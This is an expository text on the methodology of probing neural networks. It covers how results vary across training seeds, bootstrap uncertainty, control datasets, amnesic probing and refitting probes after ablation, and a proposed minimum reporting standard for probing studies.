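A probing result that holds across many datasets may still be specific to one network. Most of the studies so far probed a single trained copy of each model, and training the same way but starting from different random weights might have given a different result. Few researchers can afford to train extra copies, so two groups have trained sets of copies and released them for others to probe.

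### Twenty-five copies of BERT

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained BERT-Base 25 times, each time with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 Google TPU chips.

"The MultiBERTs: BERT Reproductions for Robustness Analysis" distinguishes a model *artifact*, one particular set of trained weights, from the *procedure* that produced it, meaning the architecture, the training data, the loss and the method of initializing the weights. A probe of the original BERT tests an artifact, but researchers often word the conclusion as if it applied to the procedure.

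"The MultiBERTs: BERT Reproductions for Robustness Analysis" has a main example that works like a probing experiment. It froze each of 25 BERTs pretrained with different random seeds, then trained a two-layer network on each one's representations to work out whom a pronoun refers to. It tested the networks on Winogender, a set of sentences about 60 occupations with male, female and neutral pronouns. Accuracy varied little between BERTs, at 62.6 ± 1.2%. Bias, measured as the correlation between a network's gender preference for each occupation and US employment statistics, ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher with only one BERT could therefore have reported almost no bias or strong bias.

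To find out whether the classifiers caused this variation, Sellam and colleagues trained five per BERT, each with different initial weights and a different order of training data. Averaging each BERT's five classifiers gave 0.45 ± 0.11 across the 25 BERTs, while averaging random groups of five, regardless of which BERT they belonged to, gave 0.45 ± 0.05. The two spreads would have been about the same if the BERTs had been interchangeable, so most of the variation came from BERT's own training. They then trained 25 classifiers on each of five BERTs, two of which averaged 0.368 and 0.571. Training more classifiers on the first BERT would have made its average more precise but would not have revealed this difference.

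### Resampling seeds and examples together

Sellam and colleagues also tested whether training on text with swapped pronouns ("he" for "she" and the reverse) reduces the bias. They gave the existing BERTs some extra training on such text and trained 25 new BERTs on it from scratch. The average bias was 0.256 with extra training and 0.192 from scratch. This difference of 0.064 is uncertain because there are only 25 runs of each kind and because there are only 60 occupations. The *Multi-Bootstrap* takes both into account:

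1. Put the results in a table with a row for each model seed and a column for each test example. If a model has several probe seeds, average them first.
2. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some seeds appear twice and others not at all.
3. Draw the columns in the same way.
4. Calculate the score from the drawn rows and columns.
5. Repeat this many times (Sellam and colleagues used 1,000). The spread of the scores estimates the uncertainty.

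To compare two methods, the researcher calculates the difference in every round. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the difference has the wrong sign. For the two ways of using swapped pronouns, the result depended on what was resampled:

| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Model seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Resampling only the seeds tests whether new BERTs would show the same difference on these 60 occupations, and they probably would. We can be much less confident that the difference would hold for other occupations.

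The extra training also allows a *paired* comparison, because each BERT has a score before and after. The researcher draws the same seeds for both, so a BERT that starts with an unusually high bias doesn't distort the difference. Extra training reduced the bias by 0.162 on average (p = 0.001), even though the ranges before and after overlapped. A probing study could likewise pair each trained network with its own starting weights to get one trained-minus-untrained difference per seed.

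The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of seeds. With three, one resample in nine draws the same seed three times, and the bootstrap underestimates the spread due to seeds by about 18%.

### Ten runs of Pythia at each of five sizes

The MultiBERTs come in only one size, and BERT is no longer typical of language models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine training runs to the original Pythia run at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten per size. The seed changes both the starting weights and the way documents are combined into training sequences. Each run has 154 snapshots, including one from before training.

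Van der Wal and colleagues probed for seven properties, including part of speech, named entities, sentiment and topic. Their linear probes read a weighted mix of all the layers and minimise a description length like Voita and Titov's variational code. At every model size, the scores began to improve around training step 1,000 of 143,000 and had mostly levelled off by step 10,000. They conclude that representations remain similar across seeds.

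The paper plots the spread between seeds as shaded bands but doesn't give the numbers, so another researcher can't look up whether a one-point difference between two Pythia models is larger than the usual difference between seeds. It also measures how far the probes' directions turned during training, but only between successive snapshots of the same run, which doesn't show whether models from two runs store a property in the same directions.

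In two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs, seeds 3 and 4, training loss spiked and accuracy on ordinary benchmarks dropped. A researcher who picked one of the ten at random would have a one in five chance of studying a faulty run. Even runs with similar accuracy often gave different answers to the same question. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance, 1 for identical answers), settled at about 0.5. If runs choose each of four options equally often, this means two runs give the same answer about 62% of the time.

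The release also includes six extra runs at 160 million parameters, meant to separate the effects of starting weights and data order. Three were supposed to change only the starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that these three in fact kept both the starting weights and the data order of the original run, and differ from it because the optimiser kept a first gradient that depended on the seed. A researcher who trusted the labels could have taken a small spread as evidence that starting weights hardly matter. The researchers trained their own runs instead, on 8 graphics processors rather than the original 32. They warn that this difference alone can make runs diverge, because it changes the order in which gradients are added and so the rounding errors.

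### Six sources of variation

The model seed is one of six things that can change a probe's score. The others are the test sample, the data split, the probe's initial weights, the draw of control labels and the draw of random weights for an untrained baseline.

The test sample matters even if nothing else changes. For an accuracy p on n independent examples, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 85% accuracy on 200 test examples, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/200) = 0.025, or 2.5 points, so the 95% range runs from about 80% to 90%. Halving the standard error takes 800 examples. Averaging five probes on the same 200 examples doesn't reduce it much if the probes make mostly the same mistakes. A result reported as "85.0 ± 0.1 over five seeds" may therefore be far less precise than the ±0.1 suggests.

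Test error also limits what extra training runs can achieve. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points between model seeds, and all the models tend to fail on the same examples. The standard error of the average over S seeds is then roughly

√(2²/S + 2.5²)

This is 2.7 points with five seeds and still 2.5 with 25. Using five seeds and 2,000 test examples would reduce it to 1.2. Labeling more examples is usually much cheaper than training another 20 networks.

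A new data split changes both the training and the test examples. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used three splits to probe 11 language models for whether an answer is correct. The standard deviation of the AUROC was below 0.02 for ten of the models. When the probes were tested on other datasets, though, the standard deviation reached about 0.20 for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, so a single split would have given little information about how well those probes transfer. The paper also uses t-tests across the three seeds to compare its probes with another method. But the three splits draw on the same questions, so they aren't independent samples, and more splits would lower the p-value without adding any new questions.

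Results from random controls also vary between draws. As a control for an ablation, an experiment that switches off parts of a network, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) switched off randomly chosen attention heads in Pythia 1B. The score on a test of induction, which means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text, rose from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight further random choices averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%, so the original control was the most extreme of the nine. On another model, OLMo 1B, the original choice was typical. A single draw of control labels or random weights carries the same risk of being atypical, and the number of draws also limits how low a p-value can go.

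Some studies vary several sources of randomness at once. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* repeats one of its experiments with three seeds that set both the data split and the probe's initial weights. In *From Seeds to Semantics*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) probed image generators three times with the same test set, but changed the training examples and the training randomness together. Both designs give a useful overall spread but can't separate its causes. Chen and colleagues call these repetitions "replicates" because "seed" already means the random noise their generators start from. Probing papers could avoid a lot of confusion by writing "model seed" or "probe seed" in full.

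### Why five probe seeds can give the same probe

A logistic regression probe for a yes-or-no property usually minimises

J(w) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·hᵢ)) + (λ/2)|w|²

where hᵢ is a representation, yᵢ is +1 or −1, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. (The offset is left out for simplicity.) The curvature of J is

(1/n) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) hᵢhᵢᵀ + λI

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe gives to "yes". The first part is never negative in any direction, and the second is positive in every direction. J is therefore shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and a probe trained until it gets there ends up with the same weights wherever it started.

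Training such a probe from five initialisations produces the same probe five times, so a spread of zero is not evidence about the representation or the dataset. In the Python library scikit-learn, the default solver for logistic regression starts from zero and doesn't use the seed. The molecular benchmark mentioned earlier, in which new splits mattered far more than new initial weights, is consistent with this.

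Initialisation matters again if the researcher stops training early. It can also matter without the penalty if a flat boundary separates the training data perfectly. Larger weights then always lower the loss, so it has no lowest point. A probe with a hidden layer can have many low points, which is consistent with the high variance that Kramár and colleagues saw in non-linear probes. But the effect isn't always large. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) tested three initialisations of its probes for grammatical structure, each on five randomly generated datasets, and the largest standard deviation in any score was 0.35 points.

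For a linear probe, the useful repetitions are those with new data splits or resampled test examples. Training from two or three initialisations still helps check for convergence and takes little compute.

### One seed for 49 layers

*Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, B. S. et al., 2026) used a single seed, 42, throughout. The researchers used TIMIT, a collection of recorded English sentences, to probe the input embeddings and all 48 layers of Gemma-4-12B. This Google model has no separate speech encoder and feeds recordings almost directly to its layers in 40-millisecond pieces. Pitch was most readable at layer 4, the speaker's identity at layer 6 and individual speech sounds at layer 11.

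Within a task, every layer gets the same examples, the same five folds and the same initial probe weights. If a fold contains speakers who are hard to understand, it lowers the scores of neighbouring layers together. The variance of the difference between layers A and B is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Suppose the scores of two layers each vary by 0.0074 across folds, as the score for speech sounds did at its peak. The difference between them would vary by 0.0105 if the scores were independent, but by only 0.0033 if their correlation were 0.9. Using the same folds for both layers therefore makes the comparison much more precise than using separate folds for each.

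Rahul and colleagues don't report these paired differences. They calculate a standard error for each peak by dividing the standard deviation across folds by √5. For speech sounds, layer 10 is within one standard error of layer 11. This standard error is rough because any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their examples. The researchers sensibly describe the order of the peaks as coarse. Voicing, for example, stays within 5% of its peak from layer 2 to layer 13.

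One seed can't show how the curves would change with other folds or another sample of the recordings. For most tasks, the probes used at most 80,000 of the 357,008 pieces of sound. Different initial weights might also have changed the results, because the penalty was very weak and training stopped after 1,000 steps, so some probes may not have converged. In the deeper layers, some of the shuffled-label scores for pitch and loudness fluctuated, which the researchers attribute partly to the optimiser. Rerunning those probes with another seed would have tested that explanation.

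All 49 representations also come from one training run. Another run of the same recipe might encode speech sounds most clearly at layer 9 or 14, and training probes with more seeds on this Gemma couldn't reveal that. Rahul and colleagues call their findings a case study of Gemma-4-12B, a claim that one training run can support.

### Which claims need a second training run

A company that uses a probe to monitor one deployed model only needs to know whether the probe works on that model, so it doesn't need to repeat the training run. It must test the probe again when it releases a new version. But Zhang and Bowman's claim that language modelling teaches more syntax than translation compares two ways of training, so testing it requires several runs of each.

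| Claim | What to repeat | Trained networks needed |
|---|---|---|
| This model's layer 8 predicts tense with 85% accuracy | Resample the test examples; try several splits | One |
| Layer 8 is better than layer 7 in this model | Several splits, each shared by both layers | One |
| An MLP probe does better than a linear one on this model | Several splits and several MLP initialisations | One |
| This model's training made tense more readable | Several draws of random weights | One |
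| This architecture and training method make tense readable | Model seeds | Several |
| Training method A makes tense more readable than method B | Model seeds for both methods, paired if possible | Several for each |
| Language models in general represent tense | Model seeds and different model families | Several from each family |

Each row of the table adds to the repetitions in the rows above it. A study of a training method, for example, still has to account for the uncertainty from its test examples, as the swapped-pronoun comparison shows.

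### When retraining is too expensive

It is impractical to train a frontier language model ten times for a probing study. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) addresses this objection, arguing that whether a finding generalises is just as important when it is hard to test. It recommends open model families such as Pythia and OLMo 2, and accepts that each study need not test every kind of generality.

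One substitute is to repeat the experiment on a smaller family. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how attention heads come to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words, mainly in one copy each of Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M, then repeated part of the analysis on the nine additional seeds of Pythia-14M. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) used five seeds of Pythia-410M, including the faulty seeds 3 and 4, to check whether the network's activations can be matched to the steps of a simple algorithm. The main result held for three of the five. Of the other two, one never learned the task, and the researchers found no match for the second, which they attribute to poor training of the matching function.

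Small models can't fully stand in for large ones. Van der Wal and colleagues found that probe scores follow very similar paths at different sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99. But two curves that rise at the same time correlate strongly even if one is ten points higher, and the correlation doesn't show that the spread between seeds is the same at every size. The two faulty runs also occurred only at the largest size.

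Researchers who train their own models can repeat just the most important configuration. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether language models benefit from training on artificial data before ordinary text. Most of its results come from single runs, but the researchers used three seeds for the 3-billion-parameter set-up on which their conclusions mainly rest. The average gain on ordinary benchmarks was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so with a single run they could have seen either harm or benefit.

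Using snapshots from late in one training run requires no extra training if the developers have released them. Comparing these snapshots can show whether a result depends on exactly when training stopped. However, they share the same starting weights and most of the same training history, so agreement between them is weak evidence that another run would give the same result.

Testing other model families varies architecture, data and seed all at once. A result that holds in Pythia, Llama and Gemma is unlikely to be an accident of one run, but if it fails in one of them, the researcher can't tell which difference is responsible. The available models also aren't a random sample, because companies and research groups built them for their own purposes.

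The easiest alternative to repeating a training run is to limit the claim to the model tested. For example, the claim "In this released copy of Gemma-4-12B, speech sounds are most readable around layers 8 to 11" needs no second training run, and other researchers can check it on the same weights.

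## Properties that a model encodes without needing them

A claim that a model *uses* what a probe finds can be wrong even if the claim is limited to one released model. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on a task for which a grammatical property was useless, and their probes could still detect the property.

### Sentence pairs that are all in the past tense

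The task was natural language inference, in which the network reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "The chef made a meal" follows from "The chef cooked dinner", while "The chef cooked fish" may or may not be true. If a probe can read tense from a network trained on this task, that doesn't show that the network relies on tense, even though tense seems relevant to the task. "The shop is open", for instance, doesn't follow from "The shop was open".

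To test this, Ravichander and colleagues built *control datasets*, in which the property has the same value in every example. From the 392,702 training pairs of MultiNLI, a standard inference dataset, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Because tense never varies in these pairs, it can't help a network tell the three answers apart. They made two similar datasets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of ordinary pairs.

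They then froze each network and trained an MLP probe on separate sentences in which the property did vary. The words that carry the property, such as the main verbs, never appeared in both the probe's training and test sets, so memorising them couldn't help. These are the accuracies for a BiLSTM that averages its vectors over the sentence, in per cent, where guessing gives 50:

| Property | Pretrained word vectors: ordinary pairs | Pretrained word vectors: control dataset | Random word vectors: ordinary pairs | Random word vectors: control dataset |
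|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

With pretrained word vectors, the probe for tense beats guessing by 33 points even though tense was useless for the task. Ravichander and colleagues tested four encoders on each of the three properties. Scores were lower with the control dataset in ten of the twelve comparisons, and the average difference over all twelve was 0.8 points. The paper doesn't report how much scores vary across training runs, so this small difference may be noise.

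Some sentences in other tenses probably got into the control, because the rules that selected past-tense sentences agree with the probing dataset's own labels only 89% of the time. Attending to tense may also not help much on the ordinary pairs. The near-tie therefore shows that a high probe score is possible when the property is of little or no use, but it doesn't show that needing a property never improves its encoding.

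### Where the information came from

Most of the information about tense came from the word vectors. The networks started with GloVe vectors, pretrained on a large body of text, and adjusted them during training. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors and trained on all of MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. About two thirds of its accuracy above chance therefore depended on the pretraining.

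The source of the remaining third is unclear. The networks may have learned it from the inference task, but untrained networks also preserve much of their input, and the published comparisons don't include one. The probe may also have used words that tend to accompany the past tense, such as "yesterday".

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which they knew exactly what mattered. The premise and hypothesis are strings of the letters a and b, and the hypothesis follows if both strings begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter c after the first letter of some strings, in one of four ways:

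- **Noise:** into a random half of the strings.
- **Uncorrelated:** into premises that begin with a.
- **Partial:** into premises and hypotheses that begin with a.
- **Full:** into both strings whenever the hypothesis follows, so that c gives away the answer.

A probe predicted whether a string contained c with accuracy well above chance in all four cases, including when c was pure noise. The probe's accuracy fell when the network was smaller, while accuracy on the main task hardly changed, so a smaller network seems to discard more of the information that the main task doesn't require. Larger probes weren't necessarily more accurate.

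Ravichander and colleagues conclude that networks learn to encode properties incidentally. The noise experiment shows that c was decodable, but an untrained network might have preserved c just as well, so the experiment doesn't show that training contributed to encoding it. To show that a property was learned in training, a researcher has to compare the trained network with its initial state, including the word vectors it started with.

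A control dataset doesn't show whether the network *uses* the property, either. A network trained only on past-tense pairs was never rewarded for responding to tense, but its answers might still change if it were given the same pair in the present tense.

A model can also encode information that the task requires but fail to use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes trials in which a language model gave the wrong answer. A linear probe on the final layer still found the right answer in 74% of these trials, compared with about 2% by chance.

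### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed to test for use by removing the property and observing what the network does without it. They removed grammatical properties from BERT's last layer with a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every representation. If ŵ is that direction, scaled to length 1, then h becomes h − (h·ŵ)ŵ.
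3. Train a new probe on what remains and remove its direction too.
4. Repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing the most common label.
5. Let the network continue from the altered representations and measure how much worse it does its original task.

A property with many labels has one direction per label, so each round removes several. Removing hundreds of directions damages a network whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. In the following results, in per cent, BERT can see the word it has to predict, and its accuracy before any removal is about 94%:

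| Property | Directions removed | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
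| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information from BERT doesn't make it worse at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using the information in an earlier layer. When they hid the word to be predicted, removing phrase boundaries from some middle layers did make BERT's predictions less accurate.

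The reported Spearman correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance is 0.09, but this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. With only six properties, the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant. The phrase boundary result is better evidence that a model can encode a property without needing it.

For dependency labels, BERT lost 87 points after the removal but 82 after random removal, so very little of the loss was specific to the property. Elazar and colleagues also gave BERT the correct labels back as extra input and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for most properties but only to 74% for dependency labels, which suggests that INLP had removed other information as well.

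Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. In their runs, random removal did more damage than INLP for dependency labels and for the 45 tags. INLP had removed 779 directions for dependency labels, but BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so removing that many random directions leaves nothing.

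Two other methods, mean projection and LEACE, remove fewer directions than INLP. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average representation with that label and the average of the rest. LEACE also removes differences between labels, with a mathematical guarantee that no linear information about them remains. Both reduced the probe's accuracy about as much as INLP did. But removing dependency labels lowered word accuracy by only 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, compared with 85 with INLP. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than half a point, so these smaller drops are much better evidence that BERT uses the labels, though their size still depends heavily on the method.

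In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) used separately trained probes to measure how completely an intervention changed the intended property and how little it changed another. On BERT, no method did well on both measures in every layer. Methods that remove a property were less reliable than those that replace its value, for example by changing a subject from singular to plural.

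### Refitting the probe after an ablation

Many researchers use a shorter procedure, removing only the probe's own direction. If the network's accuracy falls, they conclude that it needed the property, and if accuracy doesn't change, they conclude that it didn't. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because the network usually still encodes the property after that direction is removed.

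Jiang trained four-layer networks of five architectures on three tasks with a known correct state after every symbol:

- **Parity:** whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.
- **S₃:** the current order of three items after a series of rearrangements.
- **Dyck:** how deeply the current bracket is nested.

Four model seeds for each combination gave 60 networks. In each one, Jiang trained a linear probe for the state, removed one of its directions and trained a new probe on the result. The new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of the 60 networks.

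Jiang explains this with a toy representation that stores a property y twice, as h = (y, y). If the probe reads only the first copy, removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second copy. The network's accuracy collapses if the network was using the first copy and stays the same if it was using the second, but y is available in both cases.

If removing one direction lowers performance far more than removing random ones, the network was relying on something in that direction. That is some evidence that it used the property, even if it could have used another copy instead. After a small drop, we can't tell whether the network didn't use the property or read it from somewhere else.

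Jiang then applied INLP, removing up to 100 of the 128 dimensions, and compared the damage with that from removing random subspaces of the same size. Damage is the share of its above-chance accuracy that the network loses. On parity and S₃, removing one direction had caused at most 4.9% damage. INLP caused between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while random removal caused at most 4%. On Dyck, removing 100 random directions was very destructive, so Jiang compared the methods at 32 directions. At that size, INLP caused 83% damage to the transformer and random removal caused 4%.

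The contrast with removing single directions may be smaller than the main text suggests. The main text reports a single-direction drop of 4.9%, but an appendix gives drops on parity of 19% for the Mamba architecture and 32% for the transformer, without explaining the difference. The removal was also often incomplete. In 12 of the 15 combinations, some or all runs reached the limit of 100 directions before the probe fell to chance. On parity, a new probe on the LSTM still reached 86% after the removal.

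As expected, these networks needed the state, since it is also the answer they were trained to give. Most of the parity tests were on the last layer, which is followed by little more than the output layer. *Refit the Probe* is therefore good evidence about how to test whether a network uses a property, but not about how often networks use the properties that probes find. Tense in an inference network is a harder case, because the network never has to output it.

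One Mamba run on parity shows a limit of the method. After INLP removed 23 directions, a new linear probe was at chance, but the network still solved the task. The network may have used a non-linear form of the information, which INLP doesn't remove.

### A single direction can be enough

Jiang's result applies to the probe's direction, and a different direction may do better. Take a yes-or-no property with average representations μ₁ for "yes" and μ₀ for "no", and let p be the share of "yes" examples. A logistic regression with all its weights at zero simply predicts p every time. At that point, the gradient of its loss is

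−p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

If the two averages are equal, the gradient is zero, and because the loss is convex, no other weights can do better on the training data. Removing the single direction μ₁ − μ₀ makes the averages equal and so defeats any such probe.

In the toy representation, this direction is (1, 1), and removing it from (y, y) leaves (0, 0). Mean projection relies on this, so it needs few directions. It could be a useful alternative for Jiang's bracket task, where removing 100 directions did a lot of damage by itself. The refitted probe is still a good check because it shows whether the removal worked on new examples.

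### Shuffling whole trajectories

Jiang also ran a control on the probes. Each sequence has a label at every position, such as the nesting depth after each bracket. Jiang gave each sequence all the labels of another sequence, in their original order, and trained a new probe. The control used ten permutations across three model seeds.

Moving whole trajectories preserves the link between a label and its position. Shuffling each label separately would break that link and set too low a baseline. For example, sequences always start at a shallow depth, so a probe given only the position could predict the depth with 24.2% accuracy, compared with 9.1% for random guessing among 11 depths. The control probes scored 24.2% to 24.3% on Dyck and 49.8% to 50.2% on parity, while the real probes scored about 100% on both.

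Jiang calls the control "selectivity" after Hewitt and Liang, although it is a shuffled-label control. The control supports the claim that the state is decodable, but it does not show whether the network uses that state.

### When a study needs a causal test

Belinkov recommends an intervention when the aim is to measure whether a model uses a property, but doesn't expect every study to run every control. The main argument for a stricter rule is that readers tend to take "the model encodes tense" to mean that tense affects what the model does. Many researchers also choose a property because they think the task requires it, which encourages the same inference.

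A compulsory causal test would often be irrelevant, for example when a company only wants to detect lies. Causal tests can also fail in their own ways, as INLP's results on dependency labels show. A paper with a poorly controlled ablation could mislead readers more than one that claims only decodability.

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), probes could decode many task variables from a network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku, but removing the probes' directions did about as much damage as removing random ones. The network may not use those variables, or it may still have been able to read them after the removal. Refitting the probes after the removal would help to distinguish these explanations.

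Even a successful intervention may support a narrower claim than the probe suggests. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the direction of a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B into sparse-autoencoder features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both measures changed 13% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones. The 13% was expected to be the highest, since the researchers chose those features partly for their effect on the answer. The 6% is better evidence that much of what the probe reads has little effect on the answer.

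A paper therefore needs to report a causal test only if it claims that the network uses or needs the property. Such a paper should report the change in behaviour after removing the property, the change after removing the same number of random directions, and the accuracy of a probe refitted after the property is removed. Jiang's refit takes only one extra probe, so there is little reason to leave it out. A paper without a causal test can still report that the property is decodable, but it should avoid phrases such as "the model relies on tense", including in its title and abstract.

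## A minimum report, with a worked example

No standards body appears to have issued a standard for probing experiments. Biologists have had a reporting standard for a comparable problem, called MIAME, since 2001. It lists the minimum that a paper must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of thousands of genes at once, so that others can interpret and repeat it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites MIAME as a precedent and argues that research on the inner workings of neural networks has no widely accepted and consistently enforced way to check its experiments. Researchers deciding which comparisons to report have to rely on differing advice from individual groups.

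### What published guidance asks for

The most detailed advice is in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. It asks researchers to start by defining the task: what they want to explain, on which inputs, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. For a probe, these could be sentiment, film reviews, linear classifiers and accuracy. Researchers should then report how well the best allowed explanation fits and whether others fit equally well. They should also give the uncertainty, compare the result with null models such as randomised networks, and state whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. *Dead Salmons* doesn't require papers to use its formal notation, but it expects them all to state their null models, uncertainty and scope.

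*Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) introduced Probe-Ably, a toolkit that automates part of this work. The user supplies files of representations and labels. Probe-Ably then trains linear probes and MLPs of many sizes, trains them again on control labels, and plots accuracy and selectivity against the probe's complexity. Testing for one property in BERT's word vectors and 12 layers, with two kinds of probe and 50 settings for each, requires 13 × 2 × 50 = 1,300 probes, or 2,600 with the control labels. Ferreira and colleagues advise users to look for trends that hold at several levels of complexity and, where possible, to compare only representations of the same size.

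If the user supplies no control labels, Probe-Ably assigns random labels to the examples. When the examples are words, this is in effect a shuffled-label control, which makes selectivity look high and so can mislead. Ferreira and colleagues instead used Hewitt and Liang's control task for their part-of-speech demonstration.

Barez and colleagues list six standards for probing studies: report a control task, use the simplest adequate probe, test for causal relevance, show the trend across layers as well as the peak, distinguish encoding from use, and check the result across seeds and data splits. The list doesn't include a surface baseline or a second dataset. Elsewhere they recommend a comparison with "random representations" but don't specify whether these are random numbers or the activations of an untrained network, and the two can give very different results.

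*E02 — Linear Probe*, an online guideline, treats selectivity above 0.3 as a sign of genuine structure. Hewitt and Liang's default linear probe on ELMo's first layer falls below that threshold, with a selectivity of 0.26, although they considered it one of the more informative probes.

Conferences could enforce such rules through the checklists researchers fill in when submitting a paper. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask three large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, to extend theirs. Their proposed additions cover the assumptions behind causal claims but not the baselines for a probe.

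*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, requires developers at minimum to state which results could have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered that interpretation in advance. A probing paper could usefully do this in one sentence, for example by committing to drop any claim about training if untrained copies come within two points of the trained network.

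### What to report, and when to leave it out

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), which covers models of brain recordings, pairs each control with one alternative explanation and interprets the control only for that explanation. The same principle gives a short list for probing:

| Item | Explanation it tests | The least to report | When a paper can omit it |
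|---|---|---|---|
| Probe and tuning | The score comes from a powerful probe or from picking the best of many attempts | Type and size of probe, penalty, number of training examples, layers and settings tried, and the data used to choose among them | Never |
| Surface baseline | Simple features of the input predict the label | Score of the strongest classifier without activations, on the same split, and the features it uses | If the design of the data rules out surface cues, and the paper explains how |
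| Control task or shuffled labels | Control task: the probe memorises words. Shuffled labels: the procedure leaks test labels | Which of the two, what keeps a common label, the score and the number of draws | Control task: if the labelled units don't recur between training and test. Shuffled labels: if the researcher fixed every choice in advance and chance is known |
| Untrained model | The input and architecture make the property readable without training | Which weights are random, the number of copies, and their average and highest scores | If the paper claims nothing about what training contributed |
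| Further datasets | The probe relies on a peculiarity of one dataset | Every score, including reversals, and the score of a probe trained on each new dataset | If the claim names one dataset and goes no further |
| Seeds and error bars | The result is due to chance | Number of test examples, an interval, and what each seed changes | Error bars: never. Extra training runs: if the claim concerns one released model |

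A paper that claims the network uses the property needs a causal test as well.

Much of a minimum report fits in a paragraph. *Why2Speak* (2026) probes a language model for its decision to intervene or abstain. In little more than a hundred words, it gives the type of probe, its penalty, the size of the split, the layers, a word-count baseline and a shuffled-label control over five seeds. It also states that the researchers chose the layer using only the training data. If each seed is one shuffle, five can't give a p-value below 1/6, so the average of the shuffled-label results is useful for spotting a leak but not for a significance test. The paper's paragraph doesn't mention an untrained model, which the study would need for comparison if it claimed that training had taught the model this distinction.

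The control labels should match whatever structure a probe could exploit, which isn't always word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning to separate "recovering" states from failed ones. The success rate depends on a state's position in the chain, so a probe could score well by decoding the position. One control therefore gives every state at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this shuffle, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

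Researchers can also work out the size of the test set beforehand. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of test examples:

n ≥ (z₁ + z₂)² / (3(A − ½)²)

A is the AUROC the researcher wants to distinguish from chance, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the acceptable rates of false positives and misses. At 5% false positives and 20% misses, z₁ is 1.64 and z₂ is 0.84. Detecting an AUROC of 0.60 then takes about 206 examples, and detecting 0.55 takes about 825, assuming independent examples and equally common labels. The formula covers only comparisons with chance. A comparison with untrained networks that score well above chance usually involves a smaller gap and needs more examples.

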